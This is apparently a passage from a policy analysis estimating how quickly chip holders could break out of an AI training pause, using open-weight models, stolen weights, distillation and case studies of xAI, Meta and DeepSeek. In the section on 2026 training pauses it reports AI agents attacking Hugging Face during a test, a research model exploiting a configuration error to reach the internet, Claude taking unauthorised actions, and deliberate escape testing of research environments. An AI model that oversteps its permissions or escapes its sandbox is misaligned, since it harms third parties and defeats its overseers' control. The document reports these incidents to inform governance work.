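The company would need those eight months to train a model from scratch. If it started with a model that had already completed its main training run, it could go straight to reinforcement learning and finish in four months on the same 100,000 H100e.

An existing model shortens a breakout, as Iran's partly enriched uranium did, because much of the work has already been done. The effect can be larger for AI because Iran had to enrich its own uranium and could use each kilogram only once, whereas a holder of chips can copy a model that another company trained and reuse it as often as it likes.

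A breakout estimate that ignores the starting model can be badly wrong. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Grok 4 scores 147 and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute (4.2 × 10^24 FLOP against 5 × 10^26). If the end point is a model as good as Grok 4, the breakout time is the time it takes to download DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 165 days for training one from nothing on 100,000 H100e.

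The comparison probably makes DeepSeek look better than it should. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. But the difference is a hundredfold, so it would still be large after substantial corrections for both. The Grok 4 run is a reasonable reference for the size of a training run, though a poor one for ability.

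### An open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so every holder of chips can start from at least the best one available. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag grows to six months.

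Both figures may be too low, because results on private benchmarks were weaker and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. But the Chinese company Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which, according to Interconnects, cut the lag to perhaps three to five months.

The lag also depends on the capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, such as a 32-step intrusion into a company network, it matched a model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

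AISI warns that its result doesn't cover other capabilities. It also doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October, of a six to seven month cyber lag for GLM-5.3, so open-weight models may not have matched those jumps yet. In May, ten weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer lag of six to twelve months for China in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

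A holder who wants a more capable model than the one it downloaded has to train that model further. The table shows four cases in which a developer did this. The FLOP figures and scores come from Epoch AI, except in the last row. The training times in days assume that 100,000 H100e run at 10 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning. At 1 percent, training would take ten times as long.

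| Starting model | Result of further training | FLOP in the starting model | FLOP added | Index score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.7 × 10^24 | 133 to 142 | under 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 × 10^24 | 133 to 146 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 141 to 148 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | about 33 × 10^24 | not given | 38 |

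DeepSeek added about a quarter to V3's compute and gained 13 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This took eleven months, most of which must have gone on finding the methods, building the training tasks and running experiments. Some of the methods are now public, so a chip holder starting today wouldn't have to find those again.

The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which is free to download. Cursor says that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, and the last row of the table assumes that Cursor measured this compute in FLOP. By that figure, starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor only 15 percent of the compute. The saving was about a quarter for the previous version, Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

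Other developers use much less compute on this stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build language models, reports that reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU hours for one family of models, or 17 percent of the compute. That would take 100,000 chips 14 hours. The study predicts that the share will rise as models produce longer chains of reasoning and use more tools. If it does, downloading a model will save a smaller share of the FLOP, though the user will still skip the experiments behind it, which usually cost more than the main run.

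Further training can't make up for every weakness in the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained very small models on fixed compute budgets and varied the split between the main training run and reinforcement learning. At low budgets, extra reinforcement learning didn't compensate for a weaker start. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as budgets grew. Frontier models have many thousands of times as many weights, so these exact shares don't apply to them.

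Cursor's experience also supports this. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says a better main training run led to better results from reinforcement learning. After building extensively on Kimi K2.5, Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. That would be roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the size of the Grok 4 run.

### What the lag implies for the shortest breakout

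As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the published lags, like Gan's calendar lag, are backward-looking. A four-month lag therefore doesn't imply a four-month breakout time, and how long a follower needs to reach today's frontier has to be forecast separately.

The breakout time is typically zero for any level of capability that the closed frontier passed more than four months ago, because someone has probably published a model that good. For today's frontier, the lag between closed and published models is closer to a maximum breakout time than a minimum. A state with no training programme could wait about four months, or six to seven for hacking ability, and download a model that matches today's frontier, provided that developers kept publishing at the present rate.

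A holder that didn't want to wait could train the best available model further. That model is about 8 index points behind today's frontier, and the cases in the table made similar gains with a few days of computing on 100,000 H100e. The shortest possible breakout to today's frontier would therefore take weeks for a team that already has the methods and training tasks. The breakout could be longer, because later points on the index may need more computing than earlier ones.

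If developers stopped publishing stronger models during a pause, nobody could break out simply by waiting for one. But nobody could withdraw the models already published, so the best of them would remain everyone's starting point for as long as the pause lasted. An estimator should measure how far that model is from the end point, even for a holder that has never trained anything.

### A rival's stolen weights

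Stolen weights give a thief the finished model straight away. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. The thief also needs a few chips and the code that runs the model. If the stolen model is already at the end point, the thief needs no more compute to reach it. The protections that a company applies when it serves a model, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, don't come with the weights. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

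If the end point is a model more capable than the stolen one, the thief has the victim's starting model but not its training tasks, unpublished methods or staff. Further training might still take few FLOP, as it did for DeepSeek, but the thief would have to learn how to do it on an unfamiliar model.

Theft doesn't fit into a central estimate because there is no good way to put a probability on it. It is better to calculate a separate breakout time for a holder that has stolen the leader's best model, and to say that this case is possible. Stolen weights can also keep spreading after the theft is discovered. In April 2017 hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. The agency couldn't take it back, and in June other hackers used it in an attack that did about $10 billion of damage. Barnett thinks authorities might stop weights from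 spreading further if only a small group had them, but that they would struggle to verify it.

### The outputs of a stronger model

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers.

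Training a model on another model's answers takes very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active weight per token. Training a model with 37 billion active weights, as R1 has, on 100 billion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about a week at 35 percent utilisation. That is about a fifth of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

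More of the compute goes to the model that learns from the answers, because distillation works less well the smaller that model is. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but not ten. If the factor were between three and six, the 165-day run would take between 28 and 55 days.

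Distillation can save far more compute when the goal is a narrow skill. On one set of mathematics problems, it cut the compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more. So distillation matters most when the end point is a single capability, such as hacking, and the holder doesn't care how well the model does at anything else.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because models usually learn to reason across many kinds of task through their own trial and error. Anthropic also says that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. Since training on the existing model's answers takes so little compute, that minimum presumably comes from everything else a developer has to do.

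Developers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says that distillation and access to smuggled and foreign chips keep Chinese laboratories close to American ones, and that stopping both could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells the models in question and is lobbying for tighter controls. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's own work on design and data, which Moonshot says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. K3's strength is some evidence for Interconnects' view, but neither side has published the training data that would settle the question.

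The more important question for a breakout estimate is which models the holder can still query. If a pause left the strongest models on sale, a follower could keep training on their answers. A company could make this harder by reserving its best model for a few customers, but the follower could still use answers collected before the restriction.

### The actor's own stored weights

A leading developer has the best starting point because it holds its own strongest model, earlier versions saved during training and the recipe used to make them. Its breakout time is zero for any capability level it has already reached. It can also skip the main training run if more reinforcement learning would be enough to reach a higher level. At the Abilene site, OpenAI would then need about 11 days instead of three and a half weeks to produce another model of Grok 4's size.

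Stored weights also become more useful over time, because a developer can return to them with better methods. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same copy of Kimi K2.5 that it had used for Composer 2. A company that stored a model at the start of a ten-year pause could return to it with ten years of better methods if research on them had continued, whether permitted or not.

The comparison with uranium fails when the goal is a much larger model. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is always most of the way to 90 percent, but the FLOP used to train a stored model count only towards models built on its weights. A developer that needs ten times as many weights generally has to train them from scratch, though the old model can still generate training data and help with the research.

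Nobody knows in advance whether further training will bring a given model to a dangerous level of capability. An estimator should therefore calculate a leading developer's breakout time both with reinforcement learning alone and with a new main training run, and use the shorter time for planning.

### Models that speed up AI research

A strong starting model can also do some of the research needed for the next one. For this reason, the September proposal for a pause predicts that progress will be fastest just before AI becomes dangerous. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could improve methods quickly by running, without a new training run, so chips that a treaty allowed only for running models could still shorten a breakout.

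How much this matters depends on how much research speeds up. Suppose the remaining work would take a year at today's pace. If the pace rose evenly to double today's as the work advanced, the work would take a little over eight months. If it rose to ten times today's, the increase Gan assumes, the work would take about three months.

The evidence for a steep rise comes mostly from developers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and "leading" work under human supervision isn't the same as doing it alone. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

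The effect on overall pace is much less clear. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two Anthropic findings are compatible, because if Claude had done 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone about 35 percent faster. Doubling the pace that way would require Claude to do half the work instantly. In April Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

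The hypothetical 15-month project from the previous section shows why faster research can have a small effect on breakout time. If AI halved the time for experiments, data and training environments, the company would finish only one month sooner, because it would then have to wait for its site. Even with a site already running, it would save only two and a half months, and training would still take eight months.

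AI could shorten that training by finding better methods. Better methods usually cut the FLOP needed threefold a year. If methods improved twice as fast, the FLOP needed would fall ninefold in a year, and the 165-day run would then take 18 days instead of 55. But testing new methods at large scale uses many chips, so a holder whose chips are busy might not get the full benefit.

For now, a central estimate should include a modest speed-up from using existing models as research assistants, and a pessimistic one should allow for at least a doubling of pace. Analysts should revise both whenever developers report a sustained change of pace. They should be especially cautious when the end point is a model that can do AI research unaided, because the models just below it would be the most useful assistants for reaching it.

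### Estimates that assume deletion

Destroying the strongest models, as the September proposal calls for, would lengthen breakout time by removing the best starting points. But a company that deleted every copy couldn't prove that it had done so.

Barnett describes problems beyond the copies spread across chips during training and the versions saved along the way. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every step, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief, because it runs the building. A thief or an employee might also have taken a copy before any inspector arrived.

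An estimate that assumes deletion is therefore reliable only if the model was in fact deleted. For the prepared company at the start of this section, the breakout time is eight months if it deleted its model and four if it kept a copy. If the model had already reached the end point, a hidden copy would reduce the breakout time to zero. A government relying on the eight-month estimate could not know that it had less time.

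Monitoring chips still helps if a hidden model isn't yet dangerous, because control of large stocks can stop its owner from training it much further. The 16 H100e that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored might be enough to run such a model, but at 10 percent utilisation they would need about 14 years to supply the compute that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. If the model is already dangerous, counting chips does little, and Barnett concludes that governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

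Even after verified deletion, a holder's staff would remember which methods had worked, so they could repeat the training with fewer experiments. They could also start from the best open-weight model instead of from nothing.

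## Checking estimates against developers that tried to catch up

No state has broken out of an AI agreement, so nobody can check breakout estimates against a real breakout. The closest comparison is with developers that had money, had or expected to get chips, and could try to reach the frontier. Their timelines show how long some steps took in practice, such as turning a new cluster into a strong model or replacing outdated methods.

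### xAI had to build its cluster

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The company had plenty of money but no models. By September 2024 its best model was Grok-2, which it had trained on 15,000 chips, according to Dataconomy (2024).

xAI needed many more chips for the next model. Epoch AI says it first tried to work with Oracle's cloud, then bought its own chips because it expected that to be faster. The resulting cluster, Colossus, came online in Memphis over the first weekend of September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, with 100,000 H100s. Construction took 122 days, so it must have begun around the start of May. Nvidia says that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived.

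xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 19 months after the company was founded, nine and a half months after work on its Colossus cluster began, and five and a half months after the cluster started running. According to xAI's count, reported in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* (Buntz, 2025), Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips by then.

xAI ranked Grok 3 ahead of its competitors' models, but that was its own claim. Better evidence that it had caught up came with Grok 4 in July 2025. On Epoch AI's index it is only three points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later.

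A shortage of chips seems to have delayed xAI more than anything else, since it got close to the frontier within a year of having a large cluster. It later had trouble keeping staff. In September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) listed a "talent exodus" among the topics of *xAI's Colossus 2*, when they still considered Colossus the largest single cluster in operation.

### Meta had the chips but not the methods

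Meta has had the opposite problem. At the end of 2025 its frontier laboratory was using about 1 million H100e, compared with 0.6 million at xAI. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed people. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama models from users and in independent rankings. Some critics accused Meta of training on the questions used to test models, which would have inflated its scores. An executive denied it at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

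In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale AI's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the unit. Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from the ground up. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the work leading up to the release as a nine-month rebuild from scratch.

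Meta says it improved the model's design, training procedure and data selection. It claims that these changes let it reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, April 2026).

At 35 percent utilisation, 1 million H100e would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. If the owner's methods needed ten times as much compute for the same result, the run would take about 165 days. An estimator who applies the best developer's FLOP figure to a weaker developer will therefore underestimate its breakout time.

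Meta reported the tenfold figure itself, and it compares Muse Spark with an older Meta model, so it is better evidence that Meta recovered than that it caught up with the leaders. Meta also described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it uses each generation to test its methods before training a larger one. It released Muse Spark 1.1 three months after Muse Spark, so the second model took much less time once the new methods worked.

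### DeepSeek had a strong team and few chips

A Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek in mid-2023, at about the same time as xAI was founded. DeepSeek released V3 about 17 months later, in December 2024. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

A run the size of V3's doesn't need a cluster as large as Colossus. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, and that customers can reserve chips on Google's cloud within days. With 3,000 H100e, V3's run would take 36 days at 35 percent utilisation, or 85 days at 15 percent, the low end for Nvidia's H800s.

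DeepSeek has stayed close to the leaders without overtaking them. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, roughly matched Grok 4, which was then five months old. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but DeepSeek, which is one of them, has said something similar. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. It said that Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. This was a shortage of chips for serving customers. A developer that broke out could stop serving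 customers and use those chips for training, so the shortage would matter less in a breakout than in DeepSeek's normal business. DeepSeek's small stock would still slow its experiments.

V4 is weak evidence on whether a Chinese developer could train a strong model using only Chinese chips. DeepSeek used Nvidia hardware for V3 and R1. Huawei says DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of Flash's training, but Quartz (2026) reports that outsiders don't know how DeepSeek split V4's training between Huawei and Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls.

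### The United Arab Emirates is getting chips without a frontier team

The United Arab Emirates is a useful contrast because it has money and will host many chips, but it seems never to have trained a frontier model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has been releasing its own models, called Falcon, since 2023, but none has been at the frontier.

In May 2025 the Emirates and several companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. The partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by TrendForce, a market research firm, that this part would hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips.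 At 2.5 H100e each, those chips would total about 250,000 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's forecast for December 2026.

At 35 percent utilisation, this cluster could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 66 days. But a government that seized the cluster would have no experienced team and might struggle to replace broken chips or add new ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced technology to the Emirates because of their ties to China, and the partners coordinated the agreement with the American government.

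The Emirates is hosting the chips for OpenAI, and most of them haven't arrived, so it hasn't tried and failed to catch up. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that the rest of the 1-gigawatt cluster had no confirmed completion date. Estimators can't use the case to work out how long a state would take to build a frontier team, and there seems to be no better case.

### OpenAI and Anthropic paused and restarted

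In 2026 two leading developers paused some of their training and then resumed it. They kept their chips, staff, data and model weights throughout, so these pauses come closest to a case where a developer has everything it needs to train except the decision to do so.

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, less than two months after the attack. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI counts as 11 days after the pause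 began.

Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks because its models had taken unauthorised actions, which it had disclosed in July. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The length of these pauses depended on how long the security work took. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Restarting training must have taken less than 11 days.

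A longer pause would be harder to reverse. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research is continuing and could make the run faster once it starts, so the real delay may be shorter than the calendar delay. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic could presumably move them back within days, but after a pause of several years some would have left the company and the rest would be out of practice.

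Outsiders can't check most of these dates. Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

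### How the estimates compare with these cases

The hypothetical company with 100,000 H100e took 15 months to train a model from scratch, but some of the durations in that example were invented. The histories of xAI and Meta give a rough check on the estimate.

xAI already had a team, data and an earlier series of models when it began work on Colossus. Equipping the site took four months. The main training run and the reinforcement learning take about four months each on 100,000 H100e, or two months each on 200,000. The estimate is therefore 12 months with 100,000 H100e and 8 months with 200,000. xAI started with 100,000 and ended with 200,000.

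Meta already had enough chips to train in a few weeks, so most of the estimate is the eight months that the example allows for assembling a team and building training environments. Meta's actual effort took about ten months from the announcement of the new unit.

| Case | What was missing | Estimate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 pause | The decision to resume | Almost none | 11 days, including security work |
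| xAI, from the start of work on Colossus | A large site and the training | 8–12 months | 9.5 months |
| Meta, from announcing its new unit | A new team, methods and data | Just over 8 months | About 10 months |
| xAI, from its founding | Almost everything except money | 1–3 years | 19 months |
| DeepSeek, from its founding | Most things, but it needed few chips | 1–3 years | About 17 months |

The close fit is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. The training times in the example were based on Grok 4, and Grok 3 took no more compute than that, so the xAI estimate may be a little long. The range of one to three years was for a government with a site but no team, and it is so wide that a result of 17 or 19 months hardly tests it.

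Still, the cases suggest a range. A leading developer that has only paused could be training again in days, and would then need only the training time. A company that lacks either a large site or good methods would need roughly 9 to 12 months. A new company that can hire experienced people would need about a year and a half. The cases give no upper limit for a state that has chips but can't hire such people.

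Each catch-up time ends when the company released its model to the public, but the company had a working model before then. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. A state that wanted to use a model itself would have it as soon as training ended, so these times could overstate its breakout time by weeks or months.

### Why these cases may mislead

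None of these companies hid its work. xAI put 100,000 chips in one building, and Musk boasted about it online. A secret project would have to collect its chips in small lots and find power without drawing attention, so it would probably take much longer. These cases are a better guide to an open breakout, in which a government no longer tries to hide what it is doing.

Developers that tried to catch up could also hire anyone they could afford. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal that brought in one executive and a stake in his company. If an agreement banned frontier research, a company in a country that broke the agreement could still hire at home, but foreign experts who joined it would risk prosecution.

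The followers also learned from other developers, which were publishing papers, releasing open-weight models and selling access to their best systems. If an agreement stopped all that, a follower would have only what was public when the agreement began. But that is already far more than xAI or DeepSeek had in 2023, because today's open-weight models are much stronger.

A government could also commit more resources to a breakout than these companies did. The companies had to serve customers and consider costs, whereas a government could combine the chips and staff of several companies. These developers were also trying to catch up with a frontier that kept advancing, which would not be a problem for a state aiming at a fixed level of capability.

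The largest gap in the evidence is on developers that tried to catch up and failed. People write histories of xAI and DeepSeek because they succeeded, and Meta's failure is well known because Meta is so large. Smaller companies and national projects that spent a lot on chips but never produced a strong model are much less well documented. Nobody has counted the serious attempts, but if half of them failed, the median time to catch up would be at least as long as the slowest success.

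This matters less for a pessimistic estimate. A government that wants to know how little warning it might get should look at the fastest successes, and xAI's 9.5 months from an empty factory to a model near the frontier is a reasonable figure for a company that already had a team. It would be a poor central estimate for an arbitrary holder of chips, since most holders are not comparable to xAI.

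## A worked estimate for three holders of chips

An estimator who knows what a particular holder has and lacks can do better than borrow xAI's 9.5 months. The procedure has six steps:

1. State who is breaking out, what they start with, when the clock starts and which model stops it.
2. List the stages in between.
3. Give each stage a low, a middle and a high duration, and write down the basis for each.
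4. Mark the stages that can overlap.
5. Add up the longest chain of stages that have to follow one another, once for each set of durations.
6. Report the range and name the input that causes most of it.

Three invented holders show how this works:

- **A** is a frontier developer that has paused. It has 500,000 H100e at one running site, its staff, its methods and data, and the weights of its best model. It restarts openly.
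- **B** is a state that hosts 500,000 H100e at one site, which foreign firms run. It seizes the site openly, but has no team that has ever trained a frontier model.
- **C** is a secret project with 100,000 H100e spread over about ten small sites that already have power. The example assumes that a government runs it and can borrow staff, code and data from a frontier company at home.

These sizes are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI was using about 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025, slightly more than A has. B has about twice as many chips as the first part of Stargate UAE should hold. A single smuggling case, against Supermicro employees, involves about 141,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, which is more than C needs.

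Breakout time here runs from the decision to break out until the holder finishes training a model from scratch with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. This is about the size of Grok 4's training run, although Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The end point has to be an amount of training compute rather than a level of ability, because anyone can already download a model about as good as Grok 4. The run stands in for training a dangerous model, which would take an unknown amount of compute.

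### The computing time

At 35 percent utilisation, the training-time formula gives A and B the same 33 days of computing, and it gives C 165 days.

The 33 days agree with a separate calculation by Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, of how many such runs the site could complete in a month. If GPT-4 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 such runs come to 4.8 × 10^26, so that site would need about a month for A's run. Lee used Epoch AI's own data, so this is a better check on the arithmetic than on the inputs.

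Utilisation is less certain than it appears in the formula. The Information reported that xAI was getting only about 11 percent of the peak speed of its roughly 500,000 chips, citing someone who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that "appallingly low", but said most competitors struggled to pass 40 percent. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 percent for Meta and 46 percent for Google. At 11 percent, A would need 105 days instead of 33.

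The 11 percent figure probably makes a breakout look slower than it would be. The Information explains that training tends to come in bursts, and chips sit idle while researchers study the results. A single long run has fewer such gaps. But xAI is an experienced company, and a new team might do no better.

The table assumes that reinforcement learning takes a fifth of the FLOP. The high case uses the lowest utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for each kind of training. The low case uses Google's reported utilisation for the main run and the highest value in Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning.

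| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation in the main run | 46% | 35% | 15% |
| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Days of training for A and B | 32 | 50 | 108 |
| Days of training for C, if its chips were at one site | 159 | 248 | 540 |
| Extra time for C's main run because of scattered sites | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Days of training for C at scattered sites | 179 | 314 | 849 |

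So the 33-day estimate is close to the best case for A and B, but C's best case at scattered sites would take longer than the estimated 165 days.

The allowance for scattered sites is a guess, because there seems to be no public measurement of a run this large over ten small sites. It applies only to the main run, since reinforcement learning needs less traffic between sites. C would accept the loss because small sites are easier to miss. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges that its survey won't find some obscure data centres, and that many sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". C's chips would need about 110 MW in total, or about 11 MW at each of the ten sites.

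### The other stages

All durations in the next table are assumptions, given in months as low / middle / high. The training times are the ones above, converted to months. The decimals are there so that readers can follow the sums, but the results are precise to a whole month at best.

| Stage | Can start after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, or assemble a team | the decision | 0 / 0.5 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 9 | 1 / 3 / 6 |
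| Take over the site | the decision | none | 1 / 2 / 4 | none |
| Prepare data and training tasks | the team | none | 3 / 6 / 10 | none |
| Learn methods and run experiments | the team and site | 0 / 1 / 3.6 | 8 / 12 / 23 | 0 / 5 / 18 |
| Train the model | all of the above | 1.0 / 1.6 / 3.6 | 1.0 / 1.6 / 3.6 | 5.9 / 10.3 / 27.9 |
| **Longest chain** | | **1.0 / 3.1 / 9.2** | **12.0 / 19.6 / 35.6** | **6.9 / 18.3 / 51.9** |

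**Holder A.** The middle restart time of half a month comes from OpenAI's 11-day pause. The high value of two months is a judgement of the restart time after a pause long enough for some staff to leave.

The time A needs for experiments is harder to estimate. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who says a developer wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long run. If A did this before the pause, it needs no time for experiments. The middle value of one month is a guess for the case where A only has to confirm its plan. At MiniMax, experiments took a little over three times as much chip time as the final runs. The same ratio gives a high value of about 110 days for a 33-day run.

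**Holder B.** The three to nine months for hiring a team and the time to take over the site are both guesses. The hiring estimate is longer than the two months in the earlier 15-month example because the home governments of B's recruits might object. The high estimate for the takeover is the four months xAI took to equip an empty factory, since getting a working site running again should not take longer.

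The estimate of how long B needs to learn the methods has a better basis. Meta's rebuild took nine months, and subtracting a month for training gives the low value of eight. The middle value is based on xAI, which launched on 12 July 2023 according to Converge Digest, almost 14 months before Colossus started running. In that time xAI hired its team and learned to train models on smaller clusters. The middle value for B is longer, at 18 months, because xAI could recruit from American companies and B might not be able to.

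The low value for hiring and learning together is 11 months, faster than xAI, because B can study much better public models and methods than xAI could in 2023. The high value for learning is 23 months, which is how long outsiders waited for a downloadable model as good as GPT-3. That figure is only a rough guide, since Meta, which released the model, was already experienced.

B spends these months hiring and learning while 500,000 chips sit idle. Taking over the site and preparing data overlap with that work and finish before it does, so B's middle estimate would stay the same even if getting the site running took six months instead of two.

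Finke bases a proposed notice period on a case similar to B. In this case, a state outside the agreement that was far behind acquires the chips for a run at the agreement's limit and roughly catches up with the leaders. That is a cautious assumption for a treaty, but it treats chips as the only thing the state lacked. B has the chips on the first day and still needs about a year in the best case.

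**Holder C.** The one to six months for assembling staff is a guess at how long a government would take to move a couple of hundred people unnoticed. C's experiments need as much computing as A's but take five times as long, because C has a fifth of the chips. The estimate assumes that nobody discovers the project before it finishes, and it does not include the probability of discovery.

A and B have the same number of chips and the same training time, yet A's middle estimate is 3 months and B's is 20 months. B and C have almost the same middle estimate, but B spends most of its time on people and methods, while C spends more than half of its time training.

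### Starting from a published model, and a year later

The estimates above assume training from scratch. If A and B start from a strong open-weight model instead, they can skip the main run, which leaves about 23 days of reinforcement learning in the middle case.

The open-weight model cuts A's middle estimate from 3.1 months to 2.3, and A could cut it by at least as much using its own stored weights.

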